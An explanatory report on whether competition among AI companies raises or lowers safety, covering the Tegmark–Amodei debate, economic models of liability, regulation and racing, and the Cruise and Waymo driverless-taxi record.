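Tegmark told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was just the most striking example because it had talked so much about safety. He also blames the companies for those incentives because, in his view, they spent years stalling regulation. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

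In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but says competition can also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this "Race to the Top" works. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

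There is some evidence that other developers followed Anthropic's example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first one in 2023, and some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. The example was less effective at preserving the hardest promise, to stop regardless of competitors, which Anthropic itself gave up.

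Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about the AI industry, accepts that the recruiting effect is real. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that its race to build more powerful AI makes others race too. He adds that a company doesn't need to be in front to set a good example, a point Amodei partly concedes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning.

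Amodei and Tegmark disagree about how well the labs have behaved, but both now want binding rules. Amodei proposes letting government agencies block the training or release of a model whose safeguards haven't kept up with its abilities. Such a law would hold all the large developers to a higher standard, so a company that waited to finish its safeguards would no longer fall behind one that didn't. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, has said that AI regulation will be a top priority for the party's new majority in Congress.

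## What economic models say about who pays for safety

A company has more reason to prevent harm if it has to pay for it. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of how this works for AI. In these models, competition can raise or lower safety spending, depending largely on who bears the cost of an accident.

### A firm that pays for a tenth of the harm

Suppose a firm spends x on safety, and the expected harm from its product is 100/x. Raising spending from 5 to 10 then cuts the expected harm from 20 to 10. The firm pays a share s of the harm through compensation, fines and lost business, and other people bear the rest. Its total cost is x + 100s/x.

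The firm minimizes its total cost by spending on safety until one more unit of spending reduces its harm payments by one unit. That happens when 100s/x² = 1, so x = 10√s.

| Share of harm the firm pays | Safety spending | Harm | Firm's cost | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 25% | 5 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 31.6 | 6.3 | 34.8 |

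An entrant that pays for a tenth of the harm it causes can undercut an incumbent that pays for all of its own, because the entrant's cost is 6.3 and the incumbent's is 20. If the entrant takes over the market, the total cost to society rises from 20 to about 35, and other people bear 28.5 of that.

The damage grows quickly as the share of harm a firm pays for gets small. Cutting that share from 100% to 50% costs society only 1.2, but cutting it from 25% to 10% costs almost 10. A regulator with few staff should therefore worry most about firms that pay for almost none of the harm they cause, including those that would go bankrupt before they could compensate anyone.

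Whether the entrant wins also depends on who bears the remaining 28.5. If the entrant's own customers bear it and know about it, they will count it as part of the price and stay with the incumbent. The entrant wins if the harm falls on strangers, such as New York tenants looking for a home, or if customers can't see it, as with Yotta's savers.

If the incumbent cut its safety spending to the entrant's 3.2 while still paying for all the harm, its total cost would rise from 20 to 34.8. To compete, it has to pay for a smaller share of the harm, for example by persuading a regulator to relax its obligations. Large e-cigarette companies did something similar when they pointed to illegal disposables and asked the FDA for relief.

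A minimum safety standard removes the extra harm but only part of the entrant's price advantage. If the law makes both firms spend 10 on safety, each causes harm of 10, but the entrant pays for only 1 of that harm. Its total cost is 11, so it can still undercut the incumbent, but society no longer loses when it does.

### Entrants with looser limits

The example assumes that the entrant pays less for its harm. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Safety versus performance*, worked out how much such an advantage helps a company enter the market for AI models. In their model an incumbent and an entrant each train a model of their own:

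1. Each company receives a set of training examples without answers.
2. It labels some of them with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest one.
3. It trains on the mixture, using a simple statistical method whose errors shrink with more data much as a language model's do.
4. Users choose the model that gives the more useful answers.

In Jagadeesan and colleagues' economic model, a company's reputation suffers if its AI model strays too far from the safest answers. The key assumption is that this limit is stricter for the incumbent than for the entrant. They justify it by noting that regulations such as the EU AI Act focus on models trained with the most computing power, and that the public is more likely to notice failures in a heavily used product.

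The main result is that an entrant needs only a finite amount of data, even if the incumbent has an unlimited amount. The incumbent's model is always a compromise between useful and safe answers, so at some point more data stops making it more useful. An entrant with no limit can train entirely on useful answers, and needs only enough data to beat the compromise. That amount is proportional to

(√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)

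where L measures the gap between the most useful and the safest answers, τ is the incumbent's limit, and ν is how quickly errors fall as data grows. For language models, Jagadeesan and colleagues set ν at 0.34.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much the incumbent's limit matters. If a looser limit let the incumbent use useful answers for 60% of its training data instead of 50%, its model would be harder to beat, and the entrant would need about 3.7 times as much data.

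If the incumbent's data is also finite, the entrant needs just as much data as a small incumbent and has an advantage only against a large one. In a middle range, when the incumbent's data grows tenfold, the entrant needs only about 5.6 times as much as before to keep up. Beyond that range, more data for the incumbent barely increases how much the entrant needs. An entrant with its own safety limit can still enter the market if that limit is looser than the incumbent's, but it needs more data the closer the two limits are.

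This supports the second step of the feared sequence, in which an entrant offers a comparable product without the restriction. The size of the effect depends on how much safety and usefulness conflict, which may be only a little for most tasks. Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored almost the same on research tasks, and GLM-5.3 lost little ability when researchers removed its refusals. If the most useful answer is usually also safe, the entrant gains little by loosening the restriction.

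The economic model is less helpful on the later steps. It ignores prices and assumes that all users want the same thing and that the incumbent can't respond by loosening its limit. It also covers only companies that train their own AI models. A startup that rents or downloads one can skip most of this data collection, so it faces even lower barriers to entry.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

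Many AI products have both a provider and a deployer, and a regulator has to decide which of them to regulate. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak rule for the deployer alone can make the product less safe. Their model has four stages:

1. A regulator sets a minimum safety level for the provider, the deployer, both or neither.
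2. The provider and deployer agree how to split the revenue.
3. The provider builds the model to some level of safety.
4. The deployer can improve on that level, then sells the product.

Either company can drop out, and then neither earns anything. Customers are willing to pay for safety, so revenue rises with the product's final safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost.

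In the simplest example, revenue equals the product's safety level, and the provider and deployer split it evenly. Without regulation, the provider stops at a safety level of 0.25, where a little more safety would cost the provider as much as it would bring in. The deployer adds another 0.25 for the same reason, which raises the product's safety level to 0.50.

Now suppose a law requires the deployer to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, just below the product's current 0.50. The provider can then contribute nothing to safety, because the deployer must reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. Staying is barely profitable for the deployer, which earns 0.245 and spends 0.240. The provider also earns 0.245 but spends nothing, so it does better than before. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

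| Minimum required | Provider's level | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Deployer 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Provider 0.50, deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the provider earns more by continuing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak rule backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get a share. In their own version of the 0.49 example, the companies renegotiate the split after the rule is set, and safety still falls to 0.49.

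A strict rule that applies only to the deployer raises safety, but the deployer pays for most of it. In the table's third row, the provider does just enough safety work to keep the deployer in business and takes all the profit.

When the rule covers both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would with no rule. They couldn't achieve this by agreement, because once the provider had raised safety to 0.50, the deployer would do better to raise it only to 0.75 than to 1.00 as promised. The law makes the promise believable, which may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

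The key assumption is that customers pay more for a safer product. This is reasonable for an agent that handles someone's email, but not for restrictions that customers dislike, such as refusals. The deployer also has no competitors in the basic model.

The companion-chatbot laws are the closest real example of a weak rule for deployers, the companies that run the product. If every deployer must refer suicidal users to crisis services, an AI provider might put less work into how its model handles those users. The economic model predicts this kind of response, but there is no evidence that any provider has done this.

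### When deployers compete

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition between deployers, such as travel agencies that put the same rented model in their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each deployer. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add, and finally the deployers compete for customers. The key assumption is that only deployers bear the cost of accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because deployers will pay more for a safer model.

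Each deployer aims for a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied. In the simplest version, the target follows the same square-root rule as in the first example, √(bA/λ), where b is how much more accidents cost when there is little safety training, A is how strongly a deployer's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of safety data. If deployers paid for only a tenth of the harm, b would be a tenth as large and the target would fall by about two-thirds.

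Competition leads deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, and it doesn't bear their losses. For example, if five deployers sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), each aims for about 1.9 times the safety investment that would be best for the industry's profit.

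New competitors don't necessarily make products safer, because each deployer then sells less and gains less from preventing accidents. In the same example, going from two deployers to five lowers each one's safety target by about 20%. The provider may make up for this, because its safety work benefits every deployer. If there are enough deployers, the provider may do so much that they add nothing.

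But the provider may also collect too little safety data, because its fees capture only part of the benefit. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and captures half of each deployer's gain, and the value of the data grows with the square root of the amount collected. If the deployers still do some safety training of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The deployers would gain by jointly paying the provider to collect more, but each negotiates its fee separately.

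In this model, if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and safety spending stays the same. This result assumes that every company can pay what it owes. In practice, making a partner bank responsible for an app can help because the bank may still have money after the app fails.

Open-weight models also leave everyone's safety investment unchanged as long as deployers use them only as a bargaining threat, though the provider has to charge less. If deployers switch to open-weight models, total safety investment is generally lower, because they no longer benefit from the provider's extra safety training.

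### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for deployers has no effect if it is below the level they already aim for. A higher minimum raises safety, unless it is so strict that companies stop offering the product.

The two models differ on what a deployer does when its provider contributes less to safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds a fixed improvement to whatever it receives. If the provider cuts its contribution from 0.25 to zero, an unregulated deployer still adds 0.25, so the product's safety level ends up at 0.25. The provider would lose revenue as a result, so it normally keeps contributing. A regulatory minimum of 0.49 removes that incentive because the deployer has to make up the shortfall.

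Tsoy's deployer instead aims for a fixed level of safety. If its target is 0.50 and the provider does nothing, the deployer reaches 0.50 on its own. A minimum of 0.49 therefore never changes what the deployer does, and it gives the provider no new opportunity to do less.

This difference comes from the assumed cost of safety. Laufer and colleagues assume that each further improvement by the same company costs more than the last. In Tsoy's model, each additional training example costs the same, though it prevents fewer accidents. Tsoy also attributes the disagreement to the earlier model not directly including competition between deployers.

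The talking toys offer only a little evidence about how real deployers behave. FoloToy did too little to make up for GPT-4o's weak safeguards until OpenAI cut off its access. The change fits either model, because the cutoff had made unsafe answers more expensive for the company.

A regulator that doesn't know which model is more accurate has good reason to set a substantial safety minimum for both the provider and the deployer. This avoids the backfiring in Laufer and colleagues' model. In Tsoy's model, it raises safety or leaves it unchanged, as long as the companies stay in the market.

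### Harm too large for any company to pay

Tsoy's results cover ordinary accidents, such as bad advice or abusive language, but not catastrophes. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the developer of the most capable models would bear only a tiny share of the harm.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several developers that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Moving faster improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that destroys what all the developers have. With three developers, each counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds, and none counts harm to the public.

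In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint gains. The probability of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures show how strongly incentives could matter under those assumptions and aren't estimates of the actual risk.

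Even if each developer had to account for all the risk it adds, it would not slow to the common pace, because it would still be competing for the prize for arriving first. This competition explains 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over two methods of calculation. If one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so slowing alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

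The political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn studied competition in the race to build artificial general intelligence (UChicago Harris, 2026). In their model, each developer races harder when there are more competitors. Gan describes the result as showing that splitting the industry among more developers moves resources towards speed. These developers win by arriving first, whereas the companies that deploy AI in Tsoy's model can win customers by having fewer accidents. This difference helps explain why competition can improve safety among companies that rent models and weaken it among companies that train them.

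### Driverless taxis: when the company does pay

A driverless taxi company bears a large share of the losses from its crashes because it runs the software, has no driver to blame, and needs permits that a regulator can take away.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi in San Francisco run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging the person about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service across the country. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into the company, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

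Federal and state authorities fined Cruise about $2.1 million in total, which a company of its size could easily absorb, but losing permission to operate cost it far more.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept its permits and grew. By September 2026 it operated in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

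Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, up by half from a year earlier. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, also reports that its collisions, counting even minor contact, fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, although it drove 18% more miles. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July. The pause probably reduced rides over the summer, but September was still a record.

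*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), argues that competition doesn't lead to a race to the bottom in every industry, and that it matters whether companies bear the costs of poor safety. It gives the example of driverless cars, where Cruise had a worse safety reputation and left the market, while the more cautious Waymo came to lead it.

The example supports their argument, but it compares only two companies, and General Motors gave the cost of expansion and growing competition as its reasons for leaving. Regulators also suspended Cruise partly because of what it told them, so a company that reported the same crash fully might have kept its permits.

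Most AI products also lack the conditions that held Cruise accountable. A crash happens in public at a known time, and investigators can establish which car was involved. A chatbot's effect on a depressed user is much harder to prove. California could suspend Cruise's permit, but a general chatbot doesn't need one. A startup also can't enter the driverless taxi business by renting a model for a few thousand dollars a month, so Waymo has faced few low-budget competitors with little to lose.

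Even Waymo doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars drove about 16 million miles in California with no passenger aboard, or 47.9% of their miles there. In the second quarter, they drove fewer than 12 million empty miles, or 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing cars for new areas. Waymo pays for the electricity, the wear on the cars and the staff who help them remotely, but other drivers bear most of the delay from the extra traffic.
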